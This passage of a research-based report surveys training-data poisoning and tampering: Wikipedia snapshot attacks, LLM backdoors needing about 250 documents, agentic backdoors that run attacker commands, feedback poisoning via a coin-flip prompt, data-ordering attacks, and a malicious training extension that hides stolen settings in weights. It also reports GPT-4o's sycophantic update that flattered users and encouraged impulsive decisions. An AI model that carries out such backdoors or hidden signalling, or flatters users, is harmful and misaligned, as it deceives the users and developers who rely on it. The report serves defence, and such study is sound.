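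From these figures, the team estimated that 6.5% of well-timed false edits would get into the English snapshot. In other languages the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These are success rates per edit, so an attacker who managed 1,000 edits to English Wikipedia could expect about 65 to get into the snapshot. Nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because administrators would block an account that tried to edit every article. The researchers used the public edit history and made no edits themselves.

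"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes two defences. Wikipedia could copy the articles for each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, an edit made at a random time would then have only about a 10% chance (2.5 / 24) of still being on the page when the article was copied. Or Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors would have caught about 90% of the vandalism by then.

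Both defences depend on somebody noticing the edit, so they work poorly for rarely visited articles, for languages with few editors, and for false statements that read well. The Wikimedia researchers the team contacted acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Whether 65 poisoned pages matter depends on how many an attacker needs. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

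They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models got more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest learned from 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a backdoor, so that it would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for gibberish than for predictable text, and considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

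The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all of them with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

A larger training dataset does not protect a model if attackers need a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a constant percentage. If attackers always needed to poison 0.0035% of the tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 5,400 poisoned documents, and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take more than 300,000. If 250 documents are always enough, a larger dataset helps the attacker, because a wider crawl takes in more pages that outsiders can write.

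The documents are also harder to find in a bigger dataset. If the 260 billion tokens came from 260 million documents, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model trained on trillions of tokens. Anthropic also notes that gibberish is fairly harmless, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant dangerous behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The team put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them collected, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle.

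Souly and colleagues also ran two smaller tests relevant to these limits. In one, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In the other, they poisoned the examples used to fine-tune a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both tests, success again depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their percentage of the data. But developers usually choose fine-tuning data themselves, so an outsider has less chance of tampering with it.

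### From gibberish to harmful commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a follow-up with several Anthropic authors, examined harmful behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an attacker's website.

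The most effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the computers of the company's staff, so the attacker wouldn't have to insert anything later. The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary-looking technical notes that mentioned, as a routine fact, that such paths call for the malicious command.

The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test request and counted an attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the command. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of requests even for the largest model.

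Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

These results do not confirm that 250 documents are enough for a harmful backdoor. Here 0.1% means 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 gibberish documents. The largest model still produced the command occasionally when only 0.0005% of the tokens were poisoned. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents, so a small amount can have some effect but not a reliable one. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the experiment also can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

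*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for larger models. The experiment planted opinions rather than a backdoor, for instance that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Further training on clean examples of how to answer users reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In a model a twentieth of the size, the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

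The larger model thus lost more of the planted opinion in later training, while Hu and colleagues' larger models kept more of the backdoor. This may be because clean examples affect how a model answers questions in general but almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the triggered response. The models also differed in size and training, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of poison in the same model.

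### Getting past the filters

An attacker who doesn't own a popular website can post comments on other people's. Graf and colleagues estimated how many of these would end up in a training set. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in their own copies. They multiplied three figures:

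- 3.4% of the pages had comments
- 71.9% of the planted comments were still there after a program had extracted the text
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters for language and quality

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these have no comment section. An attacker who posted only where comments are possible would need about 6,300 pages (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)), if every site accepted the comment and the archive then collected every page.

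Even then, the 250 pages might not be enough. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

Some people already feed bad data to AI developers' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examines tools that opponents of AI have built for this. Poison Fountain generates plausible but faulty code and technical text, and website owners can forward crawlers' requests to it. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages.

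In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that ran such tools, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. The researchers also searched more than 443 million of the documents in FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one Nepenthes page. This is direct evidence that deliberately bad text has entered a real training set, but it does not show that the text caused damage. A single page of nonsense can hardly matter, and the researchers did not train a model on any of the text.

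Their tests of the filters are more worrying. They checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the documents. The published filters of StarCoder2, a code-writing model, accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the public site GitHub. Of the hand-checked documents that passed, 65.2% had errors, so the filters removed few of the faulty ones.

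The filters for ordinary text varied more, accepting 0.1%, 13.0% or 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text depending on the dataset they were built for. But they mostly reacted to its format. The strictest set also rejected 99.8% of genuine technical documentation. In another test, FineWeb's filters accepted 91.9% of computer-generated nonsense when its paragraphs ended with a full stop and 16.4% when they didn't.

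A list of hashes of known bad pages would not stop Poison Fountain, which generates a new page for every request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers block the addresses that its users announce online, but this misses users who don't announce theirs. For poisoned comments, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comment sections before training or filtering them separately, which doesn't help with pages the attacker owns. Developers can run code and check that the functions it calls exist, but false statements in prose are much harder to check automatically.

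### Changing the mix without changing the data

All these attacks add bad material to the data. In a scenario described by OpenSSF, an insider adds nothing but alters a configuration file to change the mix of two sources from 50:50 to 70:30 in favour of the worse one. OpenSSF gives no measurements of the effect.

Suppose that the bank from the first section trains its fraud model on a carefully checked source with 2% wrong labels and a cheaper one with 10%. The bank accepts up to 3% in the first and 12% in the second, so both pass whatever the mix. The share of wrong labels in the training data is

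- before the change: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%
- after the change: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%

In a million records, the number of wrong labels rises from 60,000 to 76,000. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but if most of the wrong labels in the cheaper source are frauds marked as legitimate, the model learns to let more fraud through.

Hashes do not help, because every record is exactly as its supplier delivered it. Neither do filters that judge records one at a time. The bank could check a random sample of the finished training data, but the number of wrong labels is an unreliable sign of the change. In a sample of 1,000 records, the bank would expect 60 wrong labels before the change and 76 after, and chance alone often moves the count by 7 or 8. If it investigated only when it found 75 or more, it would miss the change almost half the time.

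Counting the records from each source works far better. In the same sample, about 700 records would come from the cheaper source instead of 500, and that count would vary by only about 16 by chance. To do this, the bank has to store each record's source, a practice OpenSSF recommends and calls lineage tracking. The bank should also take the source from the supplier's delivery records, because an insider who can edit the source field could hide the change.

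OpenSSF also recommends formal change control and versioning, for instance with the open-source tool Data Version Control. Keeping the mixing file under version control lets the bank see who changed the ratio and when, restore the old one, and require a second person to approve every change. The history will not show a ratio that someone typed in when starting the training job, so the bank still has to compare the file with the actual count.

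Checking the file and the count won't catch an insider who openly asks for the new ratio and gives a plausible reason, such as the cheaper source having more recent fraud. To judge that request, the second person needs to know the error rate of the whole mix, which checks on the separate sources don't provide.

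## Spam filters and chatbots that learn from manipulated user feedback

An attacker needs only an ordinary account to poison a service that trains on its users' feedback, because the service itself collects what the attacker submits. Someone who poisons a web page has to wait for a developer's crawler to collect it.

An email filter sorts incoming mail, and recipients correct it by marking a message in the inbox as spam or one in the spam folder as "not spam". The provider adds these corrections to its training data as labels and retrains the filter. The retrained filter then determines which messages people see, and therefore which mistakes they can report.

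User feedback corrects missed spam better than it corrects legitimate mail wrongly marked as spam. If false reports let a spam campaign into people's inboxes, many honest users will see it and report it. But if the filter hides legitimate mail, few recipients will notice, because most people rarely open the spam folder. A provider that assumes mail was filtered correctly unless users report otherwise will train the next filter on the same mistake.

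### False reports to Gmail

In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

This is first-hand evidence of real attacks, but Bursztein gives no figures for the number of false reports, the accounts behind them or any extra spam that reached inboxes. He calls them attempts and doesn't say whether any succeeded. Gmail also combined several systems, including a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier, so an attacker who skewed one would not necessarily have changed the final decision. Google could only count the campaigns it noticed, and a smaller one spread over more accounts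 might have looked like ordinary disagreement about what counts as spam.

A spammer needs an account that has received a message to report it as "not spam". This is a small obstacle because accounts are sold on black markets, which Bursztein describes as busy. Attackers can also use false reports to get other people's legitimate content penalised. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores.

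### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, which runs them through many companies' antivirus programs and shares the results. MITRE ATLAS includes a 2020 incident there, reported by researchers at the security company McAfee. They had noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples in a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that an unknown person had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one original into many variants.

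Antivirus programs still classified variants as ransomware even when they no longer ran. According to *Case Studies Page*, part of the catalogue that preceded ATLAS, most of the variants would not run, and they poisoned the data that models use to recognise this ransomware family.

The evidence for the poisoning claim is much weaker than for the rest. Neither account gives the number of files, names a company that trained on them, or compares any model's accuracy before and after. The motive is also unclear, because a criminal testing whether rewritten ransomware could escape detection would also upload many variants, and a careless rewrite could easily break some of them.

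An antivirus company can protect itself without knowing the motive. It can run each file in an isolated environment before training on it, and group near-identical files so that hundreds of variants count as one example.

### An early experiment on SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) reported measurements that the Gmail and VirusTotal reports lack. They attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, in a simulation where an organisation regularly retrains it on all incoming mail. The attacker makes no false reports, but sends spam messages that each contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The organisation correctly labels these messages as spam.

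SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). If *a* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *b* is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the score before a small adjustment for rare words is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a project's name appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.04% / (0.04% + 0.4%), or about 0.09. After 101 attack messages containing the name, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.83. A common word that appears in 500 legitimate and 50 spam messages starts with the same score, but adding it to the attack messages raises its score only to about 0.23. The attack therefore does the most damage to fairly rare words, such as names, which are often the best sign that a message is legitimate.

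When attack messages made up 1% of the training set (101 of about 10,000), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. This version of the attack used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. SpamBayes scored words one at a time, so the 36% does not indicate how a current filter would perform. The attack was also easy to spot, because when attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages together.

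A narrower attack, which needed fewer words, aimed to hide one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words likely to appear in that message. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed only 30% of the words in each target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

The team also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if the filter gets noticeably worse. It caught every dictionary message in a preliminary test and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it could not detect the narrower attack, because the harm appeared only when the targeted message arrived.

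### Teaching a chatbot through the thumbs-up button

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. According to MITRE ATLAS, 4chan users coordinated a campaign of abusive messages, Tay began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of its launch.

Tay's users could supply the text it learned from. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a modern chatbot only let users rate what the model has written, but Hilel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe a prompt that can make the model write the attacker's falsehood itself. The prompt asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers. For example, if the coin lands heads, the model should reply that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and if it lands tails, that no such species exists. The attacker gives a thumbs-up when the false answer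 appears or a thumbs-down when the true one does, and either rating enters the feedback log as evidence in favor of the falsehood.

The researchers built a set of such votes and mixed it with ordinary feedback, usually 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000. They then used this data to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with KTO, a method that uses single answers marked good or bad. Afterwards they asked the model about the same subjects without the coin-flip instruction.

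| What the attacker taught | Poisoned answer chosen from two options | Poisoned answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | 65%, up from 5% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

For the invented animal, the share of answers favouring the attacker rose from 5% to 65%. That is a large increase, but the final figure is only a little above the 50% expected from random guessing between two options. When the researchers asked an open question, the model reverted to what it had learned before. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

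The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in 60% of free-text solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. This code turns off the check that a program is talking to the right server, so an attacker could intercept the data. Hilel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code and only had to become more likely to do so, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it had already learned.

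For the false news, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for web text. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. A popular chatbot collects far more feedback, and the experiment doesn't show whether 100 votes would matter among millions. General ability scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

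The researchers did not attack a commercial chatbot, and companies may have protections that the experiment lacked. The simplest is to discard feedback on any conversation in which the user dictated the possible answers. This would remove every coin-flip prompt, but an attacker could look for a less obvious way to get the model to produce the falsehood.

### Why a learned preference may not change the answers

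The training method also matters. Hilel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The effect was only 11% on the two-option questions and 5% in free text. This is much weaker than KTO on the two-option questions, although they call the results comparable.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap. In its experiment, 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers hostile to AI when the prompt was about AI. After DPO training, both models tested preferred the poisoned answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs but produced such answers much less reliably on new prompts.

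The paper's suggested explanation is that DPO rewards a difference between two answers, not the probability of the preferred one. For each pair, it tries to increase

log(*p* / *p*₀) − log(*q* / *q*₀)

where *p* and *q* are the model's probabilities of writing the preferred and the rejected answer, and *p*₀ and *q*₀ are the same probabilities before training. Suppose the poisoned answer starts at 0.1% and the honest one at 50%. If training lowers the honest answer to 5% and leaves the poisoned one at 0.1%, the expression rises from 0 to about 2.3. By this measure the model has learned the attacker's preference, yet it still writes the poisoned answer only once in a thousand attempts.

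DPO is therefore not a dependable defence. The poisoned answers in these experiments were ones the models would otherwise rarely have written. An attacker who promotes an answer that is already fairly common, such as a familiar but insecure way of writing code, does not have to change the model's behaviour as much.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

User feedback can mislead training even without an attack. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

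OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

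Adding users' votes to the main signal can change which answer wins, even if every vote is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the votes count half as much as the main signal, the honest answer wins 0.85 to 0.80. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins 1.2 to 1.1.

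Before release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests and of an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version, looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that had become a reward signal. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on such a test, even if it has other problems.

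OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It has since said that it would test for sycophancy before release and that concerns about behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval, which an attacker could fake by maintaining accounts over a long period.

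OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not measure how much the votes alone contributed. It had also changed the model's use of memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

### Limiting what each person can change

Bursztein recommends limiting the number of training examples from each user, or giving a user's later reports less and less weight, so that a small group can't supply a large part of the data. With a limit of ten reports per account, a spammer who wants to file a million false reports needs 100,000 accounts. The same limit does much less against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, where 100 votes had a measurable effect, because the attacker would need only ten accounts.

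A service can also give more weight to users whose past reports proved accurate. New accounts bought in bulk would then count for little, but an attacker can build up a reputation by behaving honestly for a while. *MiniRep* (2026) describes this problem in debates between AI agents, where three malicious agents with a weight of 3 each would outvote seven honest agents with a weight of 1 each, by 9 to 7. *MiniRep* therefore checks the content of each new answer as well as the agent's record. An email provider could have staff examine a sample of reports from trusted users, especially when many of them suddenly defend the same sender.

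Limits and reputation scores don't help if the attacker is the person collecting the feedback. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated a collector who chooses who judges what but never changes a judgment. If Alice tends to be strict about health and Bob about politics, the collector can get more "unsafe" ratings by giving Alice the health questions and Bob the political ones. Both answer honestly and do the same amount of work.

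In one experiment, 104 people each judged three chatbot conversations, and a language model learned from their ratings. The share of new conversations that the model marked unsafe rose from 15.6% to 72.4% when the collector used people's past judgments to decide who rated which conversations. With a different selection of conversations, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. In a test with ratings of road hazards, making some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments made it harder to steer the model. A company that hires an outside labelling firm could require such a rule and check who was assigned which items, since manipulation is possible even when workloads are equal.

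Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the influence of individual comparisons, whoever made them. Their method is for DPO, and the attacker they consider swaps the preferred and rejected answers in up to *K* pairs. Before training, the method calculates how far such a swap could push the model:

impact = *β* × ‖*u* − *v*‖

Here *u* and *v* are lists of numbers describing the two answers, and *β* is a hyperparameter that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The impact is the same whichever answer the label favours, so an attacker can't disguise a pair by flipping its label. The method removes the *K* pairs with the highest impact. A gentler version gives them less weight instead.

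The developer doesn't need to know which pairs the attacker changed, but has to guess *K*. The method also discards honest comparisons between very different answers, which may be some of the most useful. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simple class of models, and the experiments on other models used only small ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who write new prompts to create their own examples, as Hilel and colleagues did.

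### Testing the new model before release

A provider can try to catch the effects of any false feedback that gets through before it releases a new model. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of carefully labelled attacks and normal content that every new model must classify accurately. The labels must not depend on users' reports, or the attacker could poison the test as well.

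Such a test works best against broad damage. If SpamBayes had started losing a third of legitimate mail, a few hundred trusted messages would have revealed it. A spammer who wants to get one campaign through is harder to catch. If only 10 of 10,000 test messages resemble that campaign and the new filter misclassifies all of them, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, which could look like normal variation between versions. The provider can report results separately for each known type of spam, but it can't test for a type it hasn't thought of. OpenAI's tests similarly left out sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk.

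Bursztein also suggests running the new model alongside the old one on live traffic, without letting the new one act, and comparing their decisions. This can reveal a narrow change that no one predicted. Suppose the two filters process a million messages and disagree on 2,000, of which 600 belong to one spam campaign that the new filter would let through. A reviewer who reads the disagreements will find the campaign almost immediately, whereas a random sample of 2,000 messages would include only about one from the campaign.

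People outside the feedback loop have to judge these disagreements. OpenAI's A/B test also tried a new version before full release, but it relied on users' reactions, which favoured the worse model. The provider should also keep an older trusted version for comparison, since an attacker who shifts the filter slightly at each retraining may never cause a large difference between consecutive versions.

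For Gmail, comparing the filters would probably have been the most useful of these checks, because the spammers wanted particular messages to move from the spam folder to the inbox. The same comparison would be less useful for a chatbot, because its answers vary in wording even when nothing is wrong. A developer can narrow the search by asking both versions, in free text, about subjects that received unusual bursts of feedback. Such a check could have found the insecure code in Hilel and colleagues' experiment, even though the general ability scores stayed the same.

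## Malicious software inside the training run

Poisoned web pages and false feedback both reach a model through its training data. Even if the data is clean, someone can tamper with the training software, as Tian's former colleagues at ByteDance accused him of doing. Researchers have produced better measurements of such tampering by building malicious software and using it against their own models, though none of these experiments was a real attack.

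### The programs behind one training step

In each training step, the program uses the loss and gradient for one batch of examples to update the weights. One complete pass through the training data is an epoch.

A training run uses several programs. A data loader reads the examples from disk, shuffles them and groups them into batches. A framework such as PyTorch runs the model, computes the loss and gradient, and updates the weights with its optimiser. A compiler often merges operations to make them run faster, and an extension, perhaps from the chip maker, may carry out some of them. Malicious code can change what the model trains on if it is in the data loader, or change the gradient or weights after the framework has computed a normal loss if it is in an extension.

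### Changing only the order of clean data

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that attackers can damage a model by reordering its training data, without altering any examples. The attack exploits the way stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, updates the weights after every batch. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the best direction, but the errors tend to cancel out if the batches arrive in random order.

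Suppose a model has one weight. Each of 50 batches moves it a tenth of the way towards 0, and each of another 50 moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. The best compromise is 0.5. If the two kinds of batch alternate, the weight settles between about 0.47 and 0.53. If all the batches that move it towards 0 come first, it ends at about 0.995, although the data are the same.

For a real model, let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights *w*, and let *η* be the learning rate. After both steps, the weights are approximately

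*w* − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂) + *η*²*H*₂*g*₁

where *H*₂ describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the weights change. If the batches swap places, the last term becomes *η*²*H*₁*g*₂ and the rest stays the same. The difference is tiny for one pair of batches, but an attacker can choose an order in which thousands of these differences add up.

The attacker needs code in the data loader, the storage system or another program that delivers the data, but does not need access to the model. During the first epoch, the code lets the data through and uses them to train a small model of its own. It then ranks the examples by how badly the small model performs on them and delivers them in an order based on that ranking, such as easiest to hardest.

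On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained model classified 90.5% of the test images correctly. When the attack sorted individual examples into new batches, the best accuracy was between 26% and 31%, reached in the first epoch, before the attack had begun. Afterwards the model did little better than guessing.

Keeping the batches intact and changing only their order did less damage. Test accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%, while accuracy on the training data stayed above 99%, so an engineer who looked only at the training figure would have thought the run was going well. But this drop depended on using the same batches in every epoch. When the researchers drew new batches each time, reordering them lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On a collection of news articles, reordering whole batches had almost no effect, whether or not the batches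 were redrawn.

An attack can also be brief. In one test, the researchers reordered the batches only in the tenth epoch, and accuracy was still 3 points lower at epoch 100.

The researchers also planted a backdoor using unaltered images. They calculated the gradient that a batch of images with the trigger would produce, then searched for ordinary images that together produced a similar one. The trigger worked on 91% of test images with full access to the model and on up to 68% without access. A different trigger worked on only 16% to 18% without access, compared with 10% for guessing. This method repeats some examples and omits others, so it changes more than the order of the training data.

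Hashing the dataset does not detect a change in the order of training examples, because every file is intact. Shumailov and colleagues say that developers should be able to show where the random choices in training came from. A company could fix the random seed before the run, log which examples the model received at each step, and compare the log with the expected order, recomputed on another machine. The log has to record what reached the model, because a tampered storage system can return a different example from the one the loader requested.

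### An extension that reacts to what it reads

ONNX Runtime is Microsoft's software for running and training models on many kinds of chip. Other developers can write extensions for it, which companies install to speed up their work. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension in *(A)iSpy*.

They assume that the company's training script, model and compiler aren't malicious. The extension runs with an ordinary user's permissions and starts with no information about the company's data or model. During training, it can read the current batch with its labels, and whatever weights and gradients the runtime exposes. It can change these values and store information from one step to the next. It doesn't open network connections, because the company's security staff might notice them.

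For this reason, the two main attacks need a partner outside the company. The partner and the extension share a secret agreed in advance and have no contact during the run.

In the backdoor attack, the partner contributes a poisoned image to a public dataset. The image has a trigger, the wrong label and a faint noise pattern that the extension can recognise. One such image would normally have almost no effect, but the extension removes the noise pattern, inserts the image into many later batches and enlarges its gradient. The partner can use the trigger once the company has deployed the model.

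The table shows how often the model assigned images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class after training with one poisoned image.

| Dataset | White square as trigger, without and with the extension | Slight warping as trigger, without and with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3%, 97.2% | 3.2%, 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2%, 94.7% | 1.2%, 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1%, 92.9% | 1.2%, 92.0% |

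Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 2 points. Rahaman and colleagues measured success above 97% only on CIFAR-10, although they write in their introduction that it exceeded 97% on all three datasets.

The number of poisoned images is also a little uncertain. The researchers say that one image is 0.02% of the data and that a thousandfold amplification raises its effective share to 20%. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002%, and the same amplification would raise its share to only 2%. Either they used about ten images or the attack needed less amplification than they thought. Even ten would be very few, given that without the extension, 250 poisoned images (0.5% of CIFAR-10) gave a success rate of 1% with the white square and 10% with the warping.

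The other main attack steals hyperparameters. The extension reads five settings, including the learning rate and batch size, and hides them in the finished model by changing many weights very slightly. The partner can then read them from the published weights. The team trained five language models on up to four datasets each, for 19 combinations, and ran each combination three times. All 57 runs yielded the correct settings, and the models' performance hardly changed.

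For companies that don't publish their weights, the extension trained the model to answer a few unusual but harmless-looking questions with code words. Nine questions were enough to recover all the settings, again without error in all 19 combinations.

The stolen message hidden in the weights was only 14 bits long, however, because the two sides had agreed on a list of possible values for each setting. The researchers estimate that finding the best settings independently would take 485 hours on two GPUs for the largest, 7-billion-parameter model, but only 12 hours for the smallest. They also measure the value of the theft against settings picked at random from the lists, though a competent rival would probably start with better ones.

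### Sabotage without a partner

The extension can also do damage on its own. In one attack, it waits until the model has almost stopped improving, then adds random noise to the gradients. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, final accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.9 points, with an average of 1.4. An engineer would probably blame an unlucky run or poor hyperparameters, and the company would still have paid for the whole run.

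The noise may be easier to detect than Rahaman and colleagues suggest when they call it indistinguishable from normal variation. According to their formula and settings, it was at least ten times as large as the gradient's natural spread when the noise began in eight of the nine combinations. A plot of the gradient's length just before each weight update should show a jump, as long as the extension can't alter the plot.

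In the subgroup attack, the extension changes the labels in memory for one kind of example, while the files on disk stay correct. The researchers divided the images into 40 clusters and taught the model to put one cluster in the wrong class. The model put 96% to 100% of that cluster's images in the wrong class, and its accuracy on the others fell by less than 1 percentage point. Since a cluster contains 2.5% of the images on average, such an attack is hard to detect from overall accuracy. To detect it, the hypothetical bank would have to measure accuracy separately for each type of shop.

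When the researchers ran these attacks inside ONNX Runtime, the noise lowered a very small network's performance by 1.1 points. The subgroup attack succeeded on 69% of the chosen images, clearly less than in the other tests.

### Why the usual checks missed it

Data audits miss most of this tampering because the noise, the changed labels and the examples that teach the model its code words exist only in memory. The backdoor does leave an image in the dataset, but the two filters that the team tested search for groups of suspicious examples. On the CIFAR datasets, the filters found at least 90% of the poisoned images when these made up 2.5% of the data, and practically none at 0.5% or below.

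Package signatures don't help if the publisher is the attacker, because the signature is still valid.

Five malware scanners did not detect the extension either. These scanners mostly look for known patterns, and Rahaman and colleagues found no public rules for this type of malicious extension. They acknowledge that their test therefore shows a gap in the rules and is weak evidence of how well the scanners work. Security firms could add rules for this extension, but an attacker could rewrite it to avoid matching them.

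The tests of backdoor detectors are less conclusive. BAIT, a detector for language models, classified every tested model with hidden settings as harmless. The team tested three model-level defences against the image backdoors, but only with the warping trigger, which its inventors had designed to evade those defences. The extension doesn't make a conspicuous trigger harder to find in the finished model, so a company might still detect the white square.

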